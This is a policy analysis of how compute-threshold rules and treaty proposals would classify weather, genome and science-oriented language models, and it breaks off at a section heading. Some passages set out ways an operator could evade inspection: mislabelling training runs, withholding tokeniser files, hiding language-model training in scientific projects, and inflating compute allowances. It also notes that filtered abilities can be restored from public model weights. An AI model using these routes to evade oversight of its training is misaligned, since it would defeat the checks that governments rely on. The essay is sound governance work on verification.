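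Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the Commission's figure, but the model doesn't meet the indicative test's output condition because it generates DNA sequences. The Commission could still find that it has significant generality. Biologists can use a genome model to predict the effects of mutations, locate genes and propose new sequences. These tasks are more varied than weather forecasting but much less varied than those a chatbot can handle. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether they amount to a "wide range", but they probably wouldn't treat Evo 2 like Grok 4.

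The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end if the Commission accepts this argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The presumption covers only general-purpose models, so the invented facility's theoretical peak of 10^25 FLOP would have no legal effect on a genuine weather model.

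#### The exclusions for research

Two provisions of the EU AI Act directly exempt research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is put on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

A university could therefore train a language model of any size on chemistry papers, use it only for research and rely on Article 2(6). This is tolerable in a law about products, because the developer loses the exclusion by selling the model or using it for something else. The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include downloads, cloud services and internal use that is essential for providing a service to other people. But a compute agreement would have to apply before any sale, because once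 the model existed, its owner could put it to new uses without telling anyone.

Adapting an existing model rarely creates new legal duties. Under the guidelines, a laboratory that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes its legal provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's small language model, that threshold would be nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A laboratory that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it added.

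### The United States

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was much stricter for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations. The order also covered clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, about fifty times the peak speed of the invented facility.

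The thousandfold difference reflects the fear of biological weapons, since a model that helps someone design a pathogen may be quite small. *Beyond Compute* (2025), a paper on alternatives to compute thresholds, observes that biological design tools such as AlphaFold use far less computing than advanced language models, so a single limit high enough for chatbots would miss them. Evo 2 exceeded the biological limit by a factor of 22. A weather model trained with the same amount of computing could have used 45 times as much before its developer had to report it. The word "primarily" left room for argument, since a developer who mixed DNA with a larger quantity of ordinary text could have claimed the higher limit. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

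California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has no special rule for biology. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Grok 4 qualifies as a frontier model, but Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, used 45 times fewer operations than the threshold. Its developers could also argue that DNA is not a broad dataset.

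The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The model did not have to be general-purpose, so a weather model above both thresholds would have counted. Legislators and the governor then agreed on amendments that moved the law's wording closer to California's.

These American rules, like most of the EU's, are about reporting and safety procedures, and none of them caps the size of a training run. If a legislator sets a threshold wrongly, a laboratory has some unnecessary paperwork or a company escapes some scrutiny. In a treaty that limits training, the same mistake could stop a scientific project or let a rival build a prohibited model. The domestic thresholds are therefore poor defaults for a compute agreement, although the wording of their definitions may still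 be useful.

### A draft treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. Its drafters work at MIRI and aim to halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A technical body would run the system, and an executive council, initially made up of those two countries, would oversee it.

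Article IV divides training runs by size:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without approval or oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. Either may refuse or ask for changes.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.

The limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of any model that existed before the agreement. Many such models are already public and would have broken the main limit, so the drafters want to stop people from improving them substantially.

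Scher and colleagues based these numbers on language models. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, while the ban starts a little below the training compute of strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The closely related DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24, the same amount the invented facility could have done. None of this reasoning involves weather or genomes, but the draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and a training run as any process that optimises such a system's parameters. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not catch obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

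How the draft counts operations also affects science. An operator must report the higher of the actual number of operations and the half-precision (16-bit) equivalent. Some weather models use 32-bit numbers in training. If a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, as in the draft's formula for chip capacity, those training runs count double, while the operations of a language model trained in 8-bit numbers are still counted in full.

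#### What the limits would do to scientific models

The small weather model stays under 10^22 FLOP even if its operations count double, so its developers would need no approval for the run. However, Article V requires states to declare and monitor any cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, and the model ran on 64 A100s, which come to about 20. HealDA took nearly as much computing but ran on eight H100s, which would fall below the threshold if they were a standalone cluster. The drafters picked 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

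They also list "every supercomputer" among the examples of a covered cluster. The FLOP limits don't apply to simulations, but a climate centre that runs nothing else would still have to accept continuous monitoring of its accelerators. Under Article VII, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off. A permitted simulation could therefore be shut down if inspectors could not recognise it as one.

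Larger scientific models face the approval process. The 40-billion-parameter version of AERIS, projected to take 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, would need the consent of both countries' inspectors, as would repeating the training run of the protein model xTrimoPGLM. Approved runs may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains. Techniques include network designs, ways of splitting text or data into tokens, and methods of dividing work among chips. Language-model companies have settled on a fairly standard set, but scientists often have not. GraphCast uses a mesh and Evo 2 has unusual layers, for example, so a harmless model could be held up because of its design.

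The draft also counts a large hyperparameter search, in which researchers train many versions of a model to find the best settings, as a training run. Even if the H100s ran at 1 percent of peak speed, the many small experiments in Yu and colleagues' scaling study would total about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The study would need approval if the technical body treated it as one search.

Training Evo 2 took twice as much computation as the ban allows. To stay under the limit, its developers could have trained a network of about 18 billion parameters on the same 9.3 trillion base pairs, or kept its 40 billion parameters and used less than half of the data. The limit for updating older models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. It would allow further training of Evo 2 on roughly 420 billion base pairs, under 5 percent of the amount used to train it originally.

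These limits could also tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the technical body lowered the limit at that pace, 10^24 would become about 10^23 in two years, which would ban the large version of AERIS too. The draft tries to slow this trend by restricting research on better training methods, so the limit may not need to fall that fast. But if waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days, which might put a project that scientists had planned legally over the new limit.

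#### Encouraged research and prohibited runs

Article VIII is much more permissive towards science. It restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, such as work on better methods for training general-purpose systems, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Paragraph 2 says that application-specific work "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities is permitted and encouraged". Its examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

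Article VIII therefore encourages a team that wants to train a genome model of Evo 2's size for drug discovery, but Article IV bans the training run. The draft resolves this conflict through Article IV(4), which lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

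The medical technology category in Article IV(4) might cover the genome model, but the list omits climate modelling and materials science, although Article VIII names both. Weather and materials scientists would therefore have to rely on the director-general's discretion. Each member of the executive council can also veto a carve-out, so China and the United States could block each other's genome projects for reasons that might have little to do with safety. The hypothetical facility, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have needed a carve-out before it started. Without one, even a truthful declaration would not help it, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training over the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

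The two articles are technically compatible, because Article VIII covers what people may study and Article IV covers the size of the run. Climate scientists could therefore work freely with simulations and small networks. The drafters also say that they want to allow safe, narrow models and to make carve-outs for them explicit. Still, a scientist who read only Article VIII would be misled about what the agreement permits. Listing the same fields in both articles, with a higher limit for each field, would mostly fix this, though cheaters would then know which labels to use.

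### Sorting work by its effect on AI progress

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing, regardless of the size of individual runs, divide it into work that improves AI capabilities and work that does not, and publish the shares after an outside audit. Companies would then move computing away from capabilities research. In the version on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, though they are not very confident in any particular detail.

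Their definition of capabilities work is deliberately broad and includes all computing that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. The central cases are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable AIs, and running existing models to support any of these. They count compute in GPU-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, rather than in total FLOP.

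On a fair reading, the small weather model and Evo 2 would both be permitted as research with minimal effects on AI capabilities, even if they were a hundred times larger. Training Grok 4 is capabilities work, and so is a one-hour experiment on a better optimiser for language models, though the experiment would be far below the threshold in any of the laws. The phrase "training more capable AIs" is ambiguous, because a better weather model is literally a more capable AI. Dean and Larsen's concern with AI that improves itself suggests that they mean general ability or skill at AI research, but a treaty would have to define the phrase that way.

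Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use the "non-capabilities" share in a way that greatly advances capabilities. Scientific work may not meet this condition. A team that discovers how to train weather transformers with a tenth of the computing may have found something that also works for language models, because the networks are so similar. The word "any" would make the team's experiments capabilities work from the start, even though nobody could have known that when the experiments began.

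Dean and Larsen also list misclassifying capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can happen without outright deception, when staff gradually come to choose the more convenient label. As one safeguard, they propose publishing descriptions of about thirty "non-capabilities" projects, picked at random in proportion to the computing they use, so a large, falsely labelled project would be more likely to be picked. They think stronger auditing could limit the overall error to about 6 percent. At a company with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, three times as many as the invented facility has.

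An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), avoids part of this classification problem. It would require AI companies to spend perhaps 25 percent of their computing on safety research. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because the companies know more and most projects mix the two, so it would check only that the company published its code and results. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

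The same idea could work for scientific models, whose developers often publish them anyway. It is weaker in a treaty because a government might willingly pay for a better language model even if others could copy it, and publishing a genome model could spread the abilities that raised concern in the 2023 order. The AI Futures Project also recognises that researchers may avoid using their best methods if they have to reveal them.

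The proposal also sets aside no computing for science inside AI companies. Its suggested minimums, 70 percent of computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leave 5 percent for everything else. Unless the rule gave science its own share, Google DeepMind, which built GraphCast, would have to fit both its next weather model and its work on language models into that 5 percent. A proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, leaves more room for science. It would name specific automated AI research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. Once those activities passed a threshold, it would encourage companies to move resources to other work, including new applications of AI, such as, presumably, weather and genome models.

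### The same three models under each rule

| Rule | Weather model (2.25 × 10^21) | Genome model (2.2 × 10^24) | Language model (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | no | probably not | yes |
| EU, systemic risk | no | no | presumed |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | no report | report | report |
| California's SB 53, frontier model | no | no | yes |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | no approval needed | banned without a carve-out | banned without a carve-out |
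| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII | encouraged | encouraged | not protected |
| Dean and Larsen | outside the cap | outside the cap | counts towards the cap |

The rules agree on the weather model and the language model but differ on the genome model. It is about the size of a small chatbot and its output is narrow, but misuse could be serious. Drafters need to cover it if they are worried about biological weapons, but not if they are worried only about general intelligence. A compute agreement would need to specify which of these dangers it is meant to address.

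### What each kind of test gets wrong

A limit on the **size** of a training run is the easiest to apply, because governments can estimate size from the number of chips and how long they run, without agreeing on what kind of model is being trained. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of a numerical limit that prevents disputes about wording. Falsely labeling a run as scientific would not get around a strict limit, since a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed it whether it produced a forecast or a chatbot. But such a limit would also restrict real scientific projects such as Evo 2, while allowing small but capable models such as Qwen3-8B. *Beyond Compute* also points out that developers can improve a finished model without expensive retraining or let it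 make hundreds of attempts at a problem.

An **output** test, such as the Commission's list of language, images and video, sorts most scientific models quickly and easily, because the inspector can run the model and look at what it produces. It would wrongly catch a program that only turns forecasts into written bulletins, which is why the Commission allows exceptions, and it would miss a dangerous genome model. It is also easier to evade than it seems, because a transformer's raw output is a series of numbers, and a separate file records whether number 4,817 stands for a word fragment or a patch of sky. An operator who withheld that file could make a language model look like something else, so the inspector would also need to know about the training data.

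**Generality** comes closest to what most people mean by frontier AI, and it excludes weather models of any size. But it is vague, because the European and Californian definitions both refer to a wide range of tasks, and people can disagree about how wide that is. On its own it would cover thousands of small language models that can do many things badly, so legislators add a size threshold. It also misses narrow models that are dangerous in their own field. Generality is hard to assess in advance too, since Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. California's wording helps a little, as an inspector can judge from the plans and the data, before the run begins, whether developers *designed* a model for generality.

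A developer's **stated purpose** is known from the first day, and respecting it protects scientists from officials who might otherwise choose their research subjects. But the purpose can change while the model stays the same. Article 2(6) would exclude a powerful language model that its owners used only for research, but not a harmless weather model that a company also used to sell forecasts, because research would not be its sole purpose. On its own, a purpose test gives a suspicious partner the least assurance of the five tests, since the operator supplies the evidence. Article VIII(2) of the MIRI draft is stronger because it also requires that the work not advance general cognitive capabilities.

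Testing a project's **effect on AI progress** is the most direct approach for an agreement that aims to slow AI down. The test covers small experiments that make later models cheaper, which size limits miss, and it doesn't restrict large scientific models. However, the effect of research depends on what other people do with it. A strict reading would restrict much of the methodological work in scientific machine learning, while a loose one would let a company label its language experiments as weather research. Judging individual projects also requires people who understand the code and have access to it, which is more plausible for auditors inside a company than for foreign inspectors at a national facility.

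Combining tests can offset some of these errors, but the order matters. The EU and California rules cover only models that are both large and general, so a developer can avoid them with a believable claim that its model is narrow. Such a rule would clear the hypothetical facility's weather model, but it would also reward the facility for falsely claiming to have one. The MIRI draft starts with size and then makes exceptions for safe work, so the operator has to persuade others before training. An intermediate design would use size to decide who must explain their work, and generality to decide whether the explanation is good enough. The EU's procedure for models above 10^25 FLOP works roughly like this, since the provider can rebut a size-based presumption with evidence about what the model can do. Under a similar rule, the facility would have to answer its partner's question, and it could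 clear itself by showing that its model forecasts the weather and does little else.

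## Which scientific projects are hard to classify?

Many projects described as scientific are harder to classify than a weather model. Some produce models that also write code and solve mathematics problems, and others produce narrow models of dangerous subjects such as viruses. A project may also be purely scientific but share its chips with language-model work, or lead to training methods that language-model developers can copy.

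### Language models built for science

An early example is Meta's *Galactica* (2022), which was trained on 106 billion tokens of papers, textbooks, encyclopedias, protein sequences and chemical formulae. Microsoft's NatureLM was trained on 143 billion tokens about small molecules, proteins, DNA, RNA and materials, including text that describes them. *Nature Language Model* (Xia et al., 2025) reports a clear improvement with size across versions with 1, 8 and 46.7 billion parameters. Training the largest version on one pass over that data would take at most about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, far less than the training of Evo 2.

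Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, works on a larger scale. For *Intern-S1* (2025), its researchers took Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3-235B and trained it on another five trillion tokens. They count more than 2.5 trillion of these as scientific, but they use the label loosely. They used small classifier programs to find scientific web pages, which raised the share of on-topic text from about 2 percent to about 50 percent, so roughly half of the web text they kept was still not about science. The documents they took from PDF archives probably contained less off-topic text.

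The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores its answers. They used more than 1,000 kinds of task. Some involved physics equations and chemical formulae, while others involved cryptography, board games or following instructions.

Intern-S1 has 241 billion parameters but uses about 28 billion of them for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small router inside the network sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks, the "experts". Intern-S1-Pro, which followed in March 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory trained it on another six trillion tokens. Using active parameters, the transformer formula gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for each of these two runs. That is eight times the ceiling in MIRI's draft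 treaty for further training of an existing model, but several hundred times less than the estimate for Grok 4.

The table compares the two scientific models with Qwen3-235B and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The laboratory published all of these scores itself. Higher scores are better, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Test | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
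|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 86.0 | 93.1 | 100 | 95.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | – | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| GAIA (multi-step tasks with web search) | – | – | 77.4 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| **Scientific** | | | | | |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.1 | 77.3 | – | – | – |
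| SciReasoner (problems from ten disciplines) | – | – | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Mol-Instructions (molecules and proteins) | – | – | 48.8 | 12.3 | 34.6 |

An operator could fairly say that such models meet a need that commercial models don't. Intern-S1-Pro scored about four times as high as the commercial models on SciReasoner, so a chemist or biologist has good reason to want it. The extra training was also small by frontier standards.

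The other side can point to the upper half of the table, where Intern-S1-Pro beat GPT-5.2 on general knowledge and on tasks with web search, and trailed clearly only in programming and mathematics. The laboratory also presented Intern-S1 as a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the newest models in the series go further. For *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the laboratory trained models on coding tasks and on operating a computer through typed commands. Both scientists running analyses and AI researchers building better models need these skills.

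An inspector could decide whether a model is scientific or general-purpose by comparing its performance on non-scientific tests with that of general-purpose models released around the same time. By that measure, Intern-S1-Pro is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at chemistry and biology. NatureLM is harder to classify. It outperforms general-purpose models on scientific tasks, but an inspector could not tell from that result whether it can also draft a contract or debug a program.

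Developers' design choices can make a project easier or harder to classify. NatureLM takes its instructions in ordinary sentences, whatever the field. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) objects to this reliance on natural language, partly because there is so much more ordinary text than biological or chemical data. Its goal is one generative model for all the natural sciences that doesn't depend on language in this way. It calls this goal "general-purpose", but means general within the sciences. A model that could design both a protein and a crystal but couldn't hold a conversation would be much easier to clear than NatureLM.

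### Can ability be read from purpose?

An operator might argue that a model built for science will have scientific abilities and few others. The Intern models provide some evidence on this, though none from a clean experiment.

Intern-S1 scored higher than Qwen3-235B on every test that the laboratory gave to both. The largest gain, 6.2 points, was on GPQA, which consists of biology, physics and chemistry questions. The gains were 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.7 on a test of following instructions. Intern-S1 also gained 4.5 points on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem. The scientific data may have contributed nothing to the general gains, since about half of the new training text was not scientific and the reinforcement learning included mathematics and logic. The comparison does show that the model kept the general abilities it started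 with after training on 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific text.

The laboratory took deliberate steps to get that result. According to *Intern-S1-Pro*, simply mixing scientific and general data can make a model worse at reasoning, an effect known as negative transfer. The developers rewrote database tables as sentences and varied the wording of the questions. They also put a different opening instruction before each kind of data so that the model would treat the two separately. These steps suggest that scientific training does not automatically produce general ability, and that a developer who wants both has to plan for it. An inspector who found such steps in the training plans would learn more from them than from the declared purpose.

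Scientists may also want a general model for purely scientific reasons. The laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. The general model scored higher on 17, with an average of 52.45 against 39.24. Both models learned from the same underlying dataset, but the laboratory improved the version it used for its own model, so size and generality may not explain the whole difference. If the finding holds up elsewhere, an honest biologist would choose the kind of model that a training limit is meant to restrict.

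General ability doesn't guarantee scientific ability either. The Intern-S1 team plotted the scores of leading open models and found that average scores on general tests had risen quickly, while those on chemistry and materials tests had hardly moved. So an inspector could not infer a model's general ability from its chemistry results, whether good or poor.

Specialising a general model does not require retraining it. With Intern-S2-Preview, the laboratory left the main model's 397 billion parameters untouched and attached a separate module, Intern-MemDec-4B, which had learned biology. Both predict the next token, and a small router decides how much weight each prediction gets:

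p_final = (1 − λ) × p_main + λ × p_module

The router chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each token, so the module has more influence on a question about proteins than on one about history. The average score on a set of biology tasks rose from 56.92 to 60.32. The developers prefer this approach because retraining the whole model for one field could harm its general abilities.

When an operator retrains a whole model to add biology, an inspector can ask why it didn't use this method to train a small module, which would have taken a tiny fraction of the computing. If the retraining used trillions of tokens, half of them general, the operator probably wanted a better general model as well. It may have had other reasons, since the gain from the module was modest.

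A model's purpose is a poor guide to its abilities when its training data include ordinary language. The model the developers started from and the amount of general text they added are better guides. Models trained from scratch on only pressure readings or DNA remain narrow. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on scientific text and the other on the same amount of general text, and compare them on tasks outside science.

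### Biology, where the subject is the danger

Evo 2 and ESM3 are narrow in this sense. The worry is that someone could misuse such biological models to design or alter pathogens and toxins.

According to Epoch AI's 2026 survey of biology models, the developers of both models tried to reduce this risk by removing certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data, in ESM3's case for the version whose weights anyone can download. Evo 2's developers also assessed the risks before release. Only 2.5 percent of the 1,196 models in the survey came with a documented risk assessment, and the developers of 2.3 percent reported testing for dangerous abilities.

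Safeguards, such as filtering the training data, blocking harmful outputs and restricting who may use a model, are nearly as rare. Epoch AI found them in 95 percent of frontier language models but in only 1.4 percent of the other models. Among the biological models that have any, 65 percent use safety techniques applied after the main training, 35 percent filter their data and 6 percent block outputs during use. Those percentages are consistent with a group of about 17 models, so they reflect the practices of a few careful developers and are weak evidence about the field.

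The true numbers could be somewhat higher because Epoch AI could have missed safeguards that the developers didn't mention. It used language models to extract the information from papers and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, which would have caught false claims of one. The survey did not assess whether the safeguards work. Epoch AI notes that when the weights are public, others can sometimes restore an ability that the developers had filtered out.

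There is an obvious case for permitting most of this work. The two largest categories in the survey, protein engineering and small-molecule design, are the basis of much drug research, and universities produce most of the models. A rule against training on pathogen data would also stop useful work. At least 38 of the models were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and vaccine researchers need such data.

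The argument against a general exemption is that small models can be dangerous too, which is also the reasoning behind the low biological threshold in the 2023 executive order. Epoch AI thinks that computing may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse than for biological models in general. One in five models in the survey is an adaptation of an existing one, and 58 of them build on Meta's ESM-2. A size limit would probably not detect an adaptation that gave a harmless protein model worrying abilities.

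How to classify Evo 2 depends on whether the agreement covers biological weapons. If it doesn't, the model would pass easily. If it does, inspectors would need to know how the model performs on tasks involving pathogens. A record of the training data would help, but it can't settle the question because others can retrain a public model. Direct test results would be better evidence, but two rival governments might hesitate to exchange them. Even Epoch AI leaves the safeguard information out of its public database and shares it only with people who have a legitimate interest.

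### General-purpose models lent to scientists

In November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as a national effort to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The Department of Energy, which runs the American national laboratories, leads it. By July 2026, the programme had grown to include more than 15 federal agencies and over $5 billion in federal money. The agencies share a platform that connects researchers with data, computing and AI tools, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

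In a fact sheet on 8 October 2026, the White House announced $2.4 billion in pledges from eleven companies. The Vanguard USA lists $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and smaller amounts from six others. The companies are giving software tools and compute credits (prepaid time on their computers), not cash. The fact sheet does not state what period the pledges cover, how they are divided among agencies or how they were valued.

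Much of the work seems easy to permit under a training limit. Anthropic, for example, has said it wants to give the department's researchers access to its Claude models and engineers to build tools for them. This is inference, and OpenAI and Google could use their pledges in the same way.

But the Genesis Mission covers much more than the use of finished models. The order calls for a platform with "domain-specific foundation models" and AI agents that run simulations and test hypotheses, as PYMNTS reported. One project will train models on the health records and genomes of American veterans to find disease earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. Another will develop foundation models for designing and maintaining infrastructure. In a third, the Pentagon and the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads will use AI and simulation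 to speed up the design and testing of weapons components. "Genesis Mission project" would be a nearly useless entry in a declaration, because the programme's scientific and technical work includes simulation, training and inference, and foreign inspectors would never be allowed to see some of it.

Credits make projects even harder to classify because a researcher could spend them on almost anything, including a language model's answers or training a new model. The Department of Energy (2026) listed computing, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and money together when it announced an earlier $800 million in partner commitments. At an assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, $50 million in credits would buy about 17 million chip-hours, nearly six times what the invented facility used.

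A project's purpose can also bring it close to AI development. In October the Department of Energy funded 12 further projects, some of which will use AI for semiconductor design or scientific software. Chip design is a legitimate research subject in engineering and physics, but better chips may also make AI training cheaper, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on more efficient AI chips.

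An inspector could settle most of these cases by finding out which model's weights a job changed, if any, and where the job's outputs went. The outputs matter when the job changed no weights, because a finished model can write training data or run experiments for its successor. Dean and Larsen count that as capabilities work.

Some of the pledges would make it easier than others to find out what the computing is used for. Amazon Web Services will offer up to $50 million in credits over three years, and MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* explains that researchers must submit proposals and only selected projects receive credits. Each block of credits would therefore be tied to a named project. For the pledges as a whole, The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge* reported that it was unclear how the companies would set aside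 computing for scientists.

### Weather and language models in one company

Some organisations build both scientific and language models. Huawei uses the name Pangu for a weather model and for a family of language models. Google has GraphCast and Gemini. Microsoft built the weather model Aurora, develops language models and rents computing to other companies. Bonnie Kruft, who helps lead Microsoft's AI for Science laboratory, describes its work as "very science-specific models rather than language-specific models" in Microsoft's *From forecasting storms to designing molecules*. The laboratory's work is clearly distinct from language modelling, but an outsider usually can't tell whether the two use separate chips.

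The Genesis Mission will probably make such arrangements more common. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or any other group. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply.

Few people would object if a university trained the weather model Aurora, and the same training run is no more dangerous when a technology company owns the chips. Sharing hardware also saves money, because a weather group may need a few hundred accelerators for a week and none for the next month. Without sharing, the owner would have to leave them idle afterward.

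A suspicious government would worry less about a university weather group, which probably lacks the text data, software and staff to train a competitive language model, than about a company such as Microsoft or Google, which has all of them. A real weather project could also hide language model training while using little of a facility's compute. Subramanian and colleagues' whole project took about 11,000 GPU-hours, and the hypothetical facility has enough chip time for about 260 projects of that size.

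If an agreement limits the share of a company's computing that may go to AI development, chips used only for science can also help the company train a language model, because they raise its allowance. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips may use 15 percent of them for work that advances AI, as under the cap that Larsen and Dean considered. That allows 15,000 chips. If the company buys another 20,000 chips and uses them only for weather research, its allowance rises to 18,000. Its declaration about the weather chips would be true, but it could still use 3,000 more chips for AI development. Calculating the allowance only from chips that are not used for science would avoid this, but then the company would gain by labelling fewer chips as scientific, and its scientists might lose out.

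Classifying a project depends on which chips ran which job, and when, because the owner's identity isn't enough. A declaration for a whole company or data centre is too coarse, since it could be accurate about the projects but wrong about their sizes. The company could instead reserve a separate cluster for science and keep language data off it. That would be easier to check but would leave some chips idle.

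Even a job-by-job list would not help if forecasting and language models merged. Intern-S1 can take in meteorological images as well as text, and Intern-S2-Preview has a branch that forecasts numerical series without writing the numbers out as words. A company could honestly list the training of such a model under both "forecasting" and "language". An inspector would then have to look at its general abilities, as with other language models built for science.

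### Methods that carry over

The Intern series also provides real examples of the problem with Dean and Larsen's definition, which is that some training methods may be useful for language models as well as for science. Its reports describe many methods, some useful only in science and others almost anywhere.

Intern-S1's tokeniser, the program that cuts the input into tokens, uses a method that helps only with scientific work. It recognises molecules written in chemical notation and splits them by different rules from ordinary text. Each token then covers up to 70 percent more characters of the notation than in the general-purpose models the team compared, so the model has fewer tokens to process.

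Intern-S1-Pro's routing method is much more general. In a mixture of experts, the router may send too many tokens to the same few experts. The chips that hold those experts then become overloaded or run out of memory while the others wait. Intern-S1-Pro uses eight experts for each token, so its developers divided the experts into eight groups, placed the groups on different devices, and had the router pick the best expert in each group. Every device then gets the same amount of work.

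With this and other improvements, the developers made the model four times as large as Intern-S1 and lost only about 20 percent in training efficiency. They also did most of the arithmetic for reinforcement learning in 8-bit numbers, which worked about as well as 16-bit numbers in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model. Neither method depends on chemistry or biology.

The same is true of the training schedule in *Intern-S1*. A training program processes a batch of data before each weight update. Small batches gave better results early in training, but large ones use the chips more efficiently. The team therefore tried switching from small batches to large ones after 400 billion tokens. They tested this on a language model with one billion parameters and one trillion tokens of data, and measured the results with a general-knowledge test. They then used a similar schedule for Intern-S1 itself.

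The defence of such work is that it makes the scientific model affordable. Methods also pass in both directions between scientific projects and general AI developers. Intern-S1 uses an approach to 8-bit training from DeepSeek, a Chinese language-model company, and builds on a model from Alibaba. A scientific project that only applies known methods does not advance the state of the art.

However, a better method remains useful after the project ends and may help every developer who learns of it. The Intern-S1 team has released its training software, XTuner, for anyone to use. One change to how XTuner distributes documents of different lengths among chips doubled its average speed. Such a release could undermine an agreement to slow AI progress more than one oversized genome model would.

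A reviewer could classify such a project by asking whether the gain remains without the scientific data. The team's own test of the batch schedule settles this, because they used a language model and scored it on general knowledge. That experiment was language-model research, whichever project paid for it. A method discovered on a weather model may not have been tested this way yet. A rule could therefore exempt the weather experiments and apply only when a team uses the method on a language model. The rule would depend on teams reporting that use, which they might not do if the method were valuable.

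The batch experiment used so little computing that it would be easy to overlook. By the transformer formula, one run took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The team compared three schedules, so the whole experiment took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. It would need approval only if the technical body counted the three runs as one search. The invented facility could have done all three runs in about six and a half hours.

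## Can measurements of a running computer show whether the work is science?

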